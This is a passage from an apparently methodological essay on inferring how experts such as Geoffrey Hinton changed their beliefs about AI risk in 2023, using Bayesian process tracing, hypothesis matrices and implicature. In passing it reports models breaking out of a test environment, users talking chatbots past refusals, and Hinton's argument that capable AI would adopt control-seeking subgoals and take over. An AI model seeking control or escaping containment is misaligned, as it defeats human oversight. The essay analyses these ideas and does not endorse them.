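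The 87 percent depends heavily on the 0.02, the chance that someone reports a change of mind that never happened. If that chance is 0.1, the same statement raises the probability only to 56 percent. Fairfield and Charman allow for this by always treating the evidence as "source S stated X" rather than as X. In their example, a presidential adviser says that Congress agreed to negotiate a pension reform after the president appealed to the public. If the president's chief of staff had bribed the members, the adviser might well tell the same story. In Holm's case, the evidence is that a newspaper reported her saying that her view had changed. The coder has to ask how often such a report appears without a change, whether through faulty memory, a wish to make a point or a reporter's paraphrase.

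Some political scientists would leave the numbers out. Bennett, a political scientist at Georgetown University, reports the objection that they convey false precision. He answers in *Process Tracing with Bayes* (2014) that researchers make the assumptions behind the numbers anyway and should make them openly. Fairfield and Charman agree that the values are partly arbitrary. They suggest, among other things, publishing the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own starting probabilities. A reader who initially gave Holm a 10 percent chance of having changed her mind would raise that to about 63 percent after the explicit statement.

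### Hoops, smoking guns and straws

Process tracing takes its terms for evidence of different strengths from Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). Van Evera judges a theory's predictions by how certain they are to hold if the theory is true, and by how unusual they are among rival theories.

A hoop test uses a prediction that is nearly certain but not unusual. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. If not, the accused is innocent, but plenty of innocent people were in the state too. A smoking-gun test uses a prediction that is unusual but not certain. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun moments after the shooting is very probably guilty, but a suspect nobody saw with a gun may also be guilty. A straw-in-the-wind test uses a prediction that is neither certain nor unusual, and according to Van Evera most of the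 predictions researchers work with are of this kind.

Here is one invented example of each for Holm. Each starts from a 30 percent probability that she came to think alignment was harder than she had believed. The chances are again illustrative.

| Test | Evidence | Chance if her belief changed | Chance if it did not | Probability of a change if the evidence appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
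| Hoop | Asked directly in June 2023, Holm calls alignment hard | 0.98 | 0.71 | 37% | 3% |
| Smoking gun | Holm says, "Until March I thought we would solve control as we went along, and I no longer do" | 0.30 | 0.02 | 87% | 23% |
| Straw in the wind | Holm signs a letter asking for more alignment research | 0.60 | 0.50 | 34% | 26% |

Holm told the interviewer in June that alignment was hard. We would expect her to say this if she had become more pessimistic about it in the spring, but also if she had thought it was hard for twenty years. If she had instead called it easy in June, that would have been strong evidence against a change in the spring, as would an old letter in which she already called it close to impossible.

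Van Evera also describes doubly decisive tests, which settle the matter either way, as when a bank's camera records the robbers' faces. For a change of belief, the closest equivalent would be one person's questionnaire answers to the same carefully worded question in 2021 and 2023, but such pairs are rare.

The names of these tests should not be taken too literally. Bennett once wrote that passing a hoop test was necessary for an explanation and passing a smoking-gun test sufficient, but he later withdrew this because no evidence makes an explanation completely certain or completely impossible. In his example of a smoking gun, the evidence has a probability of 0.2 if the theory is true and 0.05 if it is false, so finding it raises the theory's probability from 40 to 73 percent. Fairfield and Charman object that a ratio of four is too weak to count as a smoking gun, and they would replace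 the named tests with likelihoods. The names are still useful when coding interviews, as a reminder that finding a piece of evidence can matter a great deal even when not finding it would matter very little, or the reverse.

### Letting the explanations compete

So far, the coder has checked each piece of evidence against one possible belief change at a time. A coder who works only this way may settle on a favourite explanation early and then find support for it everywhere. Intelligence agencies have adopted techniques to counter this problem, including Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (Dhami et al., 2019).

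The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes the technique in eight steps, centred on a matrix. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then marks, row by row, whether each item is consistent with each explanation. An item with the same mark in every column has no diagnostic value, so the analyst sets it aside. After that, the analyst reads down the columns, looking for explanations to reject. An analyst can make nearly any evidence fit a reasonable explanation, so the best explanation is usually the one with the least evidence against it.

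Suppose the coder has four items on Holm and wants to know whether she changed her mind about timelines, alignment difficulty, both or neither.

| Evidence | Timeline only | Alignment only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We do not know how to control it" (May 2023) | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| "I thought we had fifty years, and now I think fifteen" (May 2023) | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
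| A private letter calling alignment "close to impossible" (2019) | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Her consulting contract with an AI company ended (April 2023) | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

The quotation about control is excluded, though it would make the best headline. The end of her contract may explain why she spoke in May, but it is also excluded because it fits every column. None of the remaining evidence counts against "Timeline only".

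Heuer then has the analyst ask what would happen if a key item were wrong. If the 2019 letter is about something else, "timeline only" and "both" are equally well supported, and the coder can no longer say whether Holm's view of alignment changed. A reader who disputes the conclusion about alignment can therefore check that one letter. The remaining steps are to report how likely each explanation is, including the rejected ones, and to name in advance what later evidence would change the verdict. For Holm, a 2021 recording in which she was optimistic about alignment would change it.

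If each of four beliefs either changed or did not, there are sixteen possible combinations, and Heuer warns that more than seven explanations may be unmanageable. It is probably best to examine each belief separately first, then build a matrix only for the combinations that are still plausible. The marks in the matrix are also crude, because evidence that fits an explanation slightly badly gets the same mark as evidence that contradicts it. Heuer allows the analyst to replace the marks with the probability of seeing each item of evidence if the explanation is true, which makes the matrix a table of likelihoods for Bayes' rule.

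### Repetition, silence and events

A researcher who becomes famous for a warning will repeat it, so the repetitions are weak evidence that her beliefs changed. Fairfield and Charman's general rule is to judge how likely each new item is given the explanation and everything already counted. If Holm says "We do not know how to control it" in one interview, she is likely to say it in the next nine whatever has happened to her beliefs. The later interviews therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and add almost nothing, except some assurance that the first reporter quoted her correctly. A coder who multiplies in the likelihood ratio of 1.2 for all ten interviews will go from 30 to 73 percent and conclude that she probably changed her mind.

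Press coverage makes the mistake harder to spot, because a dozen articles may all draw on one conversation. *The Illusion of Consensus*, a study in *Psychological Science*, reports four experiments in which people were as confident in a conclusion when all the sources relied on a single original as when the originals were independent, even right after saying that independent sources were more believable. In a later study, *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, people viewing a simulated social media feed gave the two kinds of agreement similar weight after a few posts, but gave independent sources more weight as the posts accumulated. A coder can avoid relying on this instinct by tracing each quotation back to the original interview.

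Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, argue that silence is evidence that someone lacked a belief only if the silence was more likely without the belief than with it. Suppose that Falk gave a radio interview in 2019 about using AI to read medical scans and never mentioned losing control of it. This would be little evidence that her worry in 2023 was new, because she would probably have left the subject out either way. If she had a 0.97 chance of leaving it out if she already thought alignment was hard, and a 0.99 chance if she didn't, a coder who began at 50 percent that she already thought so would end at about 49.5 percent. But if she had given an hour's lecture on the long-term dangers of AI, with chances of 0.2 and 0.9, leaving it out would lower that probability from 50 to 18 percent.

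An expert's silence on a question is also stronger evidence if someone asked it. Young and colleagues had 325 people read dialogues about a politician who ignored a question on whether a tax policy had worked. The readers took the silence as evidence that the true answer was not the one the politician would have liked to give. The inference was stronger when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member of parliament, and when the question came in Parliament, where readers understood lying to be illegal. An AI company's chief scientist who avoids a direct question about control has therefore revealed more than a professor who was never asked.

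Heuer distinguishes an unproven explanation, which has no evidence for it, from a disproved one, which has evidence against it. In 1998 American intelligence reported no indication that India would test nuclear weapons in the near term, and India then tested them. The analysts should have asked whether they could have expected to see signs of a test that India wanted to hide. The same check applies to many experts' views on alignment before 2023, because often nobody would have recorded them.

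The remaining error is to infer which belief changed from the event that prompted the change. Many people spoke out after trying ChatGPT or GPT-4, but a surprisingly capable chatbot could have changed any of the four beliefs, not just their timelines. One person might see it solve a problem she hadn't expected AI to solve until 2040, and shorten her timelines. Another might start thinking about how thousands of copies could share what they learn, and raise his estimate of how capable AI can become. A third might watch users persuade the chatbot to break its makers' rules and decide that alignment is harder than she had thought, while a colleague who sees how well it follows instructions might decide that it is easier. Someone else might have it write a convincing fraudulent letter in a language he doesn't speak, and begin to worry about criminals using AI.

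An event is more useful for dating a change than for identifying which belief changed. If Falk was still forecasting fifty years in a talk three weeks after she first used GPT-4, her first impression of it probably didn't change her timeline, though something she learned about it later might have. To find out which belief an event affected, a coder needs to know what surprised her about it.

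## What does a warning about misuse reveal about its author's other beliefs?

Many of the people who spoke out in 2023 talked about criminals, dictators and propagandists. Hinton's remark about "bad actors" made headlines, and Bengio spoke of nefarious uses. It is tempting to infer from such remarks what worried the speaker most, and then what had changed. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

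1. The expert stressed misuse.
2. People stress what worries them most.
3. So misuse is the expert's main worry.
4. The expert has only just started warning people, so the main worry is probably new, and the expert must have come to think misuse easier.

The last step fails even if the others hold, because a main worry can be decades old, or can become the main one because another worry shrank. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe from misuse at 5 percent and from misaligned AI at 10 percent. She then reads encouraging alignment research and lowers her estimate for misaligned AI to 3 percent. Misuse is now her main worry, though she hasn't changed her mind about it.

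The second step is harder to judge, because people sometimes do reveal their priorities by what they choose to mention.

### When naming one danger sets others aside

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate more than their words mean. He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them, so they expect her to give as much information as the conversation requires, to have evidence for it, to stay relevant and to be clear. If she seems to fall short, they look for an unstated thought that would make sense of what she said. When she can expect them to find it, that thought is a conversational implicature.

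In one of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance is regular. The reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. The teacher must know more, and knows that the reader wants more, so the omission has to mean something.

If we conclude from an expert's warning about misuse that she isn't worried about losing control of AI, we are making the same kind of inference. It works only if she was expected to give all her worries or the biggest one, and if she had a view on loss of control that she could have given. The reference letter meets both conditions, but a newspaper quotation often doesn't.

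What a warning implies depends largely on the question it answers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work," meaning no. If he had asked what she was doing that day, the same words would have implied nothing about the party. Now suppose a reporter quotes Ines Falk, the fictional researcher, as saying, "Terrorists could use it to design a virus."

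| What the reporter asked | What the answer implies about loss of control |
|---|---|
| "What worries you most?" | It worries her less |
| "How could this go wrong, for instance?" | Nothing |
| "Could terrorists use this?" | Nothing |
| "Are you afraid we will lose control of AI?" | She is avoiding the question, or thinks terrorists matter more |

Newspapers often print the answer without the question, and then a reader can't tell which row applies.

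An omission can also come from ignorance. Grice imagines two people planning a holiday in France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France," which implies that the speaker doesn't know the town. Similarly, a specialist in computer crime who talks only about computer crime may have no opinion on alignment. Grice adds that when several explanations would fit, the implication is indefinite too. In that case, a coder should record the belief about alignment difficulty as "unknown", not "unconcerned".

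Speakers can also cancel an implicature. "Some athletes smoke" normally suggests that not all do, but the speaker can add "indeed, all do" without contradiction. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, cancelled one by telling readers not to treat a long list of fears about AI as competing scenarios, and to imagine many of them happening at once. The words "for example" have the same effect, but an editor short of space may well cut them.

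### One speaker in one week

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, explained the extinction statement to several audiences the week it came out. His explanations show how much emphasis can vary while a person's beliefs presumably stay the same.

In an email quoted in CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics*, Hendrycks wrote that there were "numerous pathways" to large-scale harm. His first example was malicious people using AI to design bioweapons, and his second was such people releasing a rogue AI on purpose. He then described a slower danger, in which people depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer shut it down. In his remarks in Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*, he blamed an AI arms race and said "we don't know how to completely control" the technology, but he didn't mention malicious people.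 In the Center for AI Safety's press release, he counted malicious use among the "immediate" risks and set it beside the threat that future AIs could pose to human existence.

A coder who read only the CBS email might conclude that Hendrycks worried mainly about misuse, while one who read only the Fox interview would say loss of control. Weeks later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) listed malicious use as one of four categories of risk, alongside competitive races, accidents within organisations, and rogue AIs.

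Audience explains some of this variation. The center's announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, appeared on a forum where people discuss AI risk, so it could use "x-risk" (existential risk) without explaining it. A general reader needs something easier to picture. Short interviews therefore favour warnings about misuse, because anyone who had just lived through COVID-19 could understand a man-made pandemic in one sentence, whereas explaining why a machine might resist being switched off takes several paragraphs.

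Even in a long essay, the space given to each risk can be a poor measure of how much the author worries about it. *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse* (Steinhardt, 2023) is mostly about misalignment. Steinhardt did not think misuse unimportant, but he focused on misalignment because he considered the difficulty of controlling AI "even if we wanted to" unintuitive. He kept the section on misuse shorter because the subject was outside his expertise.

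Policy proposals are no easier to interpret, because one policy can serve several concerns. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter called for tracking large pools of computing power, which would help against both careless laboratories and hostile governments. Other items on its list had narrower purposes. Watermarks on AI-generated content mainly help against deception, and public funding for technical safety research mainly helps with control. Campaigning for only one of these would reveal something about a person's priorities that signing the whole list does not.

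It can still be hard to tell which risks a public statement is about. According to Fortune (2026), over 1,100 people working at AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking Washington to back tools for "deliberately pacing" the technology. The letter followed reports that two of OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed test environment, which suggests that the signatories were worried about control. But slower development would also give people more time to prepare for misuse, so the request alone doesn't show that they were worried about control.

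### Reading "extinction" as "misalignment"

Someone who mentions extinction isn't necessarily thinking of AI that turns against people. The day after the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, criticised its signatories for calling for regulation of "future rogue AI systems". Some signatories had called for this elsewhere, but the statement doesn't mention regulation or rogue AI. Its one sentence calls reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The preamble refers only to "some of advanced AI's most severe risks".

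The critics' reading was still reasonable, since the press release attributed the risk to "advanced, future AI systems". But "extinction" describes how bad an outcome would be without specifying its cause, and Hendrycks' first example of a cause was a bioweapon.

A signature doesn't prove that the signatory believed in a risk of extinction. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, published on 1 June 2023, he wrote that he did not think AI could wipe out humanity. He had taken the statement to mean that AI belonged "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as something to take seriously without panicking. The headlines surprised him, and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

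Schneier also quoted his 2018 book, where he wrote that he was "less worried about AI" than about the simpler technologies it was built from. His blog post shows that he had not become afraid of extinction, but a coder who had only the 2018 passage and his 2023 signature would have concluded that he had, because a contrast between dated statements is normally one of the better kinds of evidence.

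### What the two texts have in common

The pause letter and the extinction statement are both mixed-concern statements in practice, though they became so in different ways. The letter names many harms. It describes a race to build "digital minds" that nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control", and its four questions range from propaganda to loss of control. It doesn't mention people with bad aims, and even in the question about propaganda, "machines" would flood the world with untruths. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, does mention malicious actors. One of its examples is a 2022 experiment in which researchers showed that an AI model meant for finding drugs could propose biochemical weapons.

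The FAQ also says that the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting experts such as Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations. The other signatories first heard of it when they were asked to sign. The wording is therefore somewhat better evidence of what Bengio and Russell thought than of what the thousands of others did. The institute also acknowledged that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter, and that some names on early versions of the list were fake.

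The extinction statement doesn't say how AI might cause extinction. Hendrycks told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that the organisers kept it to 22 words to unite experts who might disagree about specific risks or remedies. To the extent that this worked, we can't tell from a signature which risk the signatory had in mind. If people who mainly fear misuse and people who mainly fear misalignment are equally likely to sign, the likelihood ratio for a signature is 1.

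The date of a signature is also weak evidence of when the signer became worried. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their concerns only in private. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, noted that many leading figures who signed the statement hadn't signed the pause letter two months earlier. They didn't necessarily become more worried in between, because the statement made no specific demand of AI companies, unlike the pause letter, which called for them to stop some of their work.

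A signature therefore supports only modest conclusions about the signer's beliefs. Someone who signed the pause letter probably wanted AI companies to be more careful, or wanted the public to start discussing AI. Someone who signed the extinction statement probably thought that severe risks from AI deserved serious attention. Signing both adds little evidence about what the person thought would cause the harm. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of Massachusetts and signed both, mentioned dangers ranging from near-term effects on minorities to long-term catastrophe.

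### Why people signed the pause letter

Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), questioned signatories directly for *Why They're Worried*. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early ones from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke with 21 signatories in person. Signatories without time for an interview could fill in one of two forms.

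Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. Only a few shared the letter's focus on threats to human existence. Some objected to most of the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

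They signed anyway because they wanted AI development to slow down and thought the letter would get attention. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, thought it would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. The roboticist Alan Winfield hoped it would bring in regulators. Baeza-Yates expected the famous names at the top to make an impression on the public. James Koppel, one of the few who worried most about human extinction, valued the letter as common ground many people could support.

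Their worries were just as varied. Most interviewees mentioned lost jobs. Others mentioned disinformation, users growing attached to chatbots, badly paid data labelers, or a few companies gaining too much power. Several feared misuse. Vardi expected more and better phishing emails. Benjamin Rosman, who leads a robotics and AI laboratory in South Africa, worried about criminals cloning voices to fake kidnappings and people using AI to make toxic chemicals. MIT's Phillip Isola was most worried about countries turning AI into weapons.

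Andrew Barto's interview shows why a single quotation can mislead. Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards, feared misuse of AI by propagandists to manipulate politics. He also warned of an alignment problem, that a system may pursue the objective people gave it and produce something they didn't want. An article that quoted only one of these warnings could have made it seem like his main concern. Barto also signed the extinction statement.

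The study has serious limits. About a quarter of the people contacted took part, and they may differ from those who didn't. The sample also leans towards MIT, and Struckman and Kupiec, who wrote the paper for a course that spring, call it exceptionally small. Every interviewee read and approved how the paper represented them, which makes misquotation unlikely but also gave people a chance to tone down what they had said.

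The study establishes that some early, expert signatories rejected much of the letter's text, but none of this allows an estimate of how many of the 50,000 signatories shared the fears expressed in it. Using a signature as evidence of a particular belief therefore requires other evidence from the same person.

One item on the forms came close to covering that belief. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that "Unintentionally misaligned AI is a greater concern than maliciously applied AI." The paper shows the ratings in a chart but doesn't discuss them. Since the forms were for people who had no time to talk, perhaps only about 16 answered. Even if everyone had answered, the ratings would show only how respondents compared the two dangers that spring, because the forms included no question about their earlier beliefs.

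### When the two dangers overlap

So far the expert's words have left open which danger they meant. Sometimes they mean both, because one danger feeds the other.

Steinhardt expected some of the largest risks from AI to combine misuse and misalignment. In his example, someone uses AI for a cyberattack like North Korea's 2014 hack of Sony. The system could develop a general drive to infect new targets and copy itself, and do damage far beyond the intended target. Attackers push AI towards more aggressive goals than ordinary developers do and are probably less careful.

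Poor alignment can also make misuse easier. Developers want their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but users find ways around the refusals. Steinhardt lists a chatbot that helped users do harm because it was trained to be helpful as an example of misalignment, and users getting past a model's safeguards as an example of misuse. The same conversation can fit both descriptions. An expert who says that "anyone can talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon" therefore believes misuse is easy, and may believe this partly because they think alignment is hard.

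To help separate an author's beliefs, a reader can ask whether the danger would remain if nobody meant any harm, and whether it would remain if developers could make AI do exactly what they intended.

| Danger | If nobody meant harm | If AI did exactly what its developers intended |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot built to refuse gives a terrorist instructions for a weapon | Disappears | Mostly disappears, unless the terrorist can retrain it |
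| Someone builds an autonomous agent and tells it to destroy humanity | Disappears | Remains |
| An AI cyberattack spreads beyond its target | Disappears | The attack remains, but the spread stops |
| A careful company's AI seeks power for itself | Remains | Disappears |

The second row is the most confusing in practice. The AI is doing what its builder wanted, but it sounds misaligned because people can't stop it. Someone could fear this outcome while thinking that alignment was easy.

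A warning about bad actors can be a sign of optimism about alignment. Steinhardt thought developers could probably deal with misalignment if they worked hard enough. On that view, more of the risk comes from people who don't try. If alignment were hopeless for everyone, it would matter less whether the people building AI were careful. But the sign is weak, because many people warn about criminals without having considered how hard alignment is.

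### When emphasis does count

A defender of the original argument can reply that this reasoning goes too far. People do talk about what worries them, so it would be strange to learn nothing from an expert who keeps bringing up misuse unprompted.

A warning about misuse is evidence that misuse is the expert's main worry, provided that the expert chose the subject and knew enough about the alternatives to have chosen one of them. Suppose an expert, Falk, can lecture on any danger from AI. A researcher coding her statements guesses that she would lead with misuse 70 percent of the time if it were her main worry, and 30 percent of the time if her main worry were loss of control. If the two worries were equally likely at the start, one lecture that leads with misuse raises the probability that it is her main worry from 50 to 70 percent. Three such lectures raise it to about 93 percent if she chose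 the subject independently each time, but it stays near 70 percent if she gave the same lecture three times. If the organisers had asked her to speak about criminals, she would almost certainly have led with misuse whichever worry was greater, so the probability would stay close to 50 percent.

An expert's statements about loss of control also matter. "I worry about misuse because I expect engineers to solve the control problem" is better evidence of her views on AI risk than any number of lectures on misuse alone, because it covers both dangers. An answer to a direct request to compare the two is also better evidence, for the same reason.

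Even 93 percent is only the probability that misuse is Falk's main worry now. To show that something changed, the coder needs an earlier occasion when she was equally free to choose what to discuss. Suppose she gave an hour's lecture to the same summer school in 2021 and 2023, and spent five minutes on misuse the first time and forty the second. Something has probably changed, but misuse might only have been more on her mind, or she might have decided that the students had heard enough about alignment. If she told them in 2021 that making a pathogen took years of training, and in 2023 that a chatbot could guide a beginner through it, her belief about how easy misuse is has very likely changed.

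## What did Geoffrey Hinton change his mind about?

Few of the people who gave warnings in 2023 had left much record of their earlier beliefs. Hinton had, partly because a journalist who happened to be standing near him at a conference in 2015 wrote down what he said about timelines, misuse and control.

### The baseline from 2015

*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, New Yorker, 23 November 2015) profiles Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* argues that AI could cause human extinction. Bostrom attended a meeting at the Royal Society in London where Hinton, who by then worked at Google, gave the keynote. Hinton told him that he didn't expect AI for decades. "No sooner than 2070," he said. "I am in the camp that is ..."

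When Bostrom asked Hinton what he meant by "hopeless", Hinton answered, "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people." He believed that agencies such as the NSA were already trying to abuse similar technology. Without that answer, "hopeless" could have referred to controlling AI, because Hinton may have borrowed the word from Bostrom, who had complained earlier that day that people either think the problem is hopeless or assume it will solve itself. Bostrom then asked why he did the research at all, and Hinton admitted that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet", so his grim view of AI evidently did not stop him from building it.

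Khatchadourian then asked him whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton seemed about to say more when they were interrupted.

This gives a dated baseline for Hinton's beliefs about timelines and alignment difficulty. The baseline for ease of misuse is only partial, because he said what governments would do with AI but not how easily anyone else could abuse it. His comparison with parents also gives a hint about the capability ceiling, since it assumes that AI will one day be more intelligent than people.

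Hinton said all of this in conversation at the end of a long day. Nobody asked him for probabilities, and he gave his views on control in two sentences.

### What he said from March to May 2023

By March 2023, when he still worked for Google, Hinton had already told CBS that he had shortened his forecast. He was guarded about the danger. When CBS asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

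The New York Times interview came out on 1 May. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* repeated its most informative passage, in which Hinton said he used to think that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that." Hinton gives his earlier view of the timeline and says he no longer holds it, which is the strongest kind of evidence that a belief changed.

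Other newspapers focused on his sentence about bad actors. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse AI, and listed easy access to AI among his main concerns. He also told the Times he feared that AI systems learn unexpected behaviour from their data and that people were starting to let these systems run code that the AI had written, but this attracted less attention than his concern about misuse.

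Hinton publicly corrected the Times article the same day. He thought it implied that he had left Google in order to criticise the company. He wrote that he had in fact left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had acted very responsibly. He did not correct the article's emphasis on bad actors, but this is weak evidence that he was content with it, because a short note defending a former employer is an unlikely place for a full account of his fears.

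Hinton gave a very different account that day to another journalist, who interviewed him for the Spectator (Lazarus, 2023, *The godfather of AI*). The issue is dated 6 May, but Lazarus met Hinton ten minutes after the Times announced his departure, so the interview belongs at the start of the sequence. Hinton said he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat" of AI wiping out humanity, but "Now I think there's a significant chance of that." According to Lazarus, Hinton's earlier qualms were about how people applied AI. He had loathed autonomous weapons, had left a job in the United States over government funding of AI, and had worried about bad actors such as Putin spreading fake news. By this account, the fear of misuse reported in the headlines predated his change of mind.

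The next day MIT Technology Review published an interview with Hinton, which *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) quoted at length. Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI systems would be more intelligent than people. He said "whether" and not "when", which suggests he changed his mind about how capable AI could become, though he also said the systems were already very close to being more intelligent than people.

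At the EmTech conference on 3 May, in a talk that Brown summarised, Hinton explained how a machine might come to seize control. An AI that can act in the world needs subgoals, smaller aims that help it reach the goal people gave it. Having more control helps with almost any aim, so a capable system will probably adopt it as a subgoal. Hinton had given Lazarus the example of a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping its spoon for its mother to pick up, because it is learning to control her. A machine could seek control without anyone wishing harm if people gave it the ability to set its own subgoals, which Hinton expected them to do because it makes systems more efficient.

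Hinton described his new timeline to Lazarus as "maybe 20 years, maybe five years", and gave the Guardian a range of 5 to 20 years. Analytics India Magazine later contrasted that range with his old estimate of 30 to 50 years.

Hinton's old estimates are fairly consistent. In 2015 the earliest date he would accept was 2070, which was 47 years away in 2023 and so within the range he remembered for the Times. The range he gave CBS in March, 20 to 50 years, starts earlier, but every version is later than what he believed by May. His new range was 2028 to 2043, so even its far end was 27 years before 2070. The questions differed slightly, since Khatchadourian wrote of AI being "achieved" and the Times quotation was about AI becoming smarter than people. The second is harder to reach, so the comparison probably understates how far Hinton moved.

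### The three reasons he gave PBS

The fullest explanation is in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), the transcript of an interview dated 9 May. Hinton said he had assumed for about 50 years that making computers more intelligent meant making them more like brains. Then he realised that computers might already be learning better than brains do. Asked whether there had been a tipping point, he named three ingredients.

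The first reason was that PaLM, a large language model built by Google, could explain why his jokes were funny. Hinton had tried it "a year or two ago". He had been using jokes to test whether such systems really understood anything, and he was "slightly shocked" when one passed. This result mainly affects the timeline. A machine had reached a milestone earlier than he expected, so the remaining milestones were probably closer too. It has little bearing on how far AI can surpass people, since people can also explain jokes.

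The second reason was a calculation. Hinton estimated that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and a model like ChatGPT about one trillion, but that the model has thousands of times as much common-sense knowledge. If a model holds a thousand times the knowledge in a hundredth of the connections, each connection holds 100,000 times as much. Hinton said this "strongly suggests" that the model has a better way of getting information into its connections. His figures are rough (in other interviews that week he said "hundreds of times" and "a thousand times"), but the conclusion would hold even if they were off by a lot.

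Hinton has since qualified the second reason. In a conversation after his 2024 Nobel Prize, published in Mounk's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, he pointed out that people live for only about two billion seconds. A brain therefore has plenty of connections but very little experience to learn from, while a language model has to fit what it learns from trillions of examples into relatively few connections. Brains and models are "solving somewhat different problems", and the brain may have a method that learns faster from little data. The second reason is therefore good evidence that models are better at fitting knowledge into few connections, but much weaker evidence that they learn more from each experience.

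The third reason came to him last, "a couple months ago". It is the usual argument for a high ceiling on AI capability, that copies of a model can pool what each has learned. Hinton estimated that they exchange trillions of bits a second by copying connection strengths, while people exchange hundreds by talking. Fortune quoted him telling the BBC that it is as if 10,000 people all knew something as soon as one of them learned it. Brains can't do this because no two are wired alike, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's brain.

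This bears chiefly on the capability ceiling, though it could also shorten a timeline, since systems that pool their learning should improve faster.

The third reason rests on a fact Hinton had known for his whole career, that programs are easy to copy. The conclusion he drew from it was new in 2023, and a change of belief that comes from thinking is as much an update as one that comes from an experiment. He told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed that "brains were better".

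In 2015 he already seemed to assume that AI would end up more intelligent than people, so it is still puzzling that he could "switch" to that view. Most likely, he had expected some distant AI to surpass people after researchers had learned much more from the brain. In 2023 he decided that the existing kind of network already had an advantage that brains could never match. That raised his estimate of how intelligent this kind of network could become, though perhaps not his estimate for AI in general. Nobody seems to have asked him in 2015 how much more intelligent than people an AI could become, so the size of the change is unknown.

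All three of Hinton's reasons were about how well machines learn. He cited no evidence about alignment or misuse, such as a model that deceived its developers, a safety method that failed, or a criminal who used a chatbot to do something that used to take a team of experts.

### Was misuse his main concern?

The PBS interview also contains Hinton's clearest answer to the headlines. He said he had mainly been talking about the "existential threat", meaning that AI systems might become more intelligent than people and take control. He called this very different from other severe threats, such as AI taking away jobs and making the rich richer and the poor poorer, or producing so many fakes that nobody would know what was true.

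The conversation then turned to fake videos. Hinton wanted governments to treat them like counterfeit money, with ten-year prison sentences for people who make them without a label. When the interviewer suggested it was too late to contain them, Hinton partly agreed, but said this was "not the main thing I'm talking about". His main concern was superintelligence taking control.

This outweighs any count of how often he mentioned bad actors, because he was comparing the dangers directly and nobody had pushed him towards that answer. The Spectator interview makes it unlikely that he was adjusting his emphasis after a week of headlines he disliked, since he had told Lazarus about the existential threat on the first day. He never explicitly ranked takeover above military misuse, because his examples on PBS didn't include robot soldiers or other weapons, but he called takeover "the main thing"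 twice in a row, without exceptions.

He also explained why he had sounded so gloomy about bad actors. He expected the United States, China and Europe to cooperate against a superintelligence takeover because none of them would want one, just as the two sides in the Cold War cooperated to avoid nuclear war. He thought fakes were harder to deal with because "some politicians would like to lose democracy". In the Times, he had said it was hard to see how to prevent bad actors from misusing AI. He seems to have thought that misuse was harder to prevent than takeover, but that takeover would be worse.

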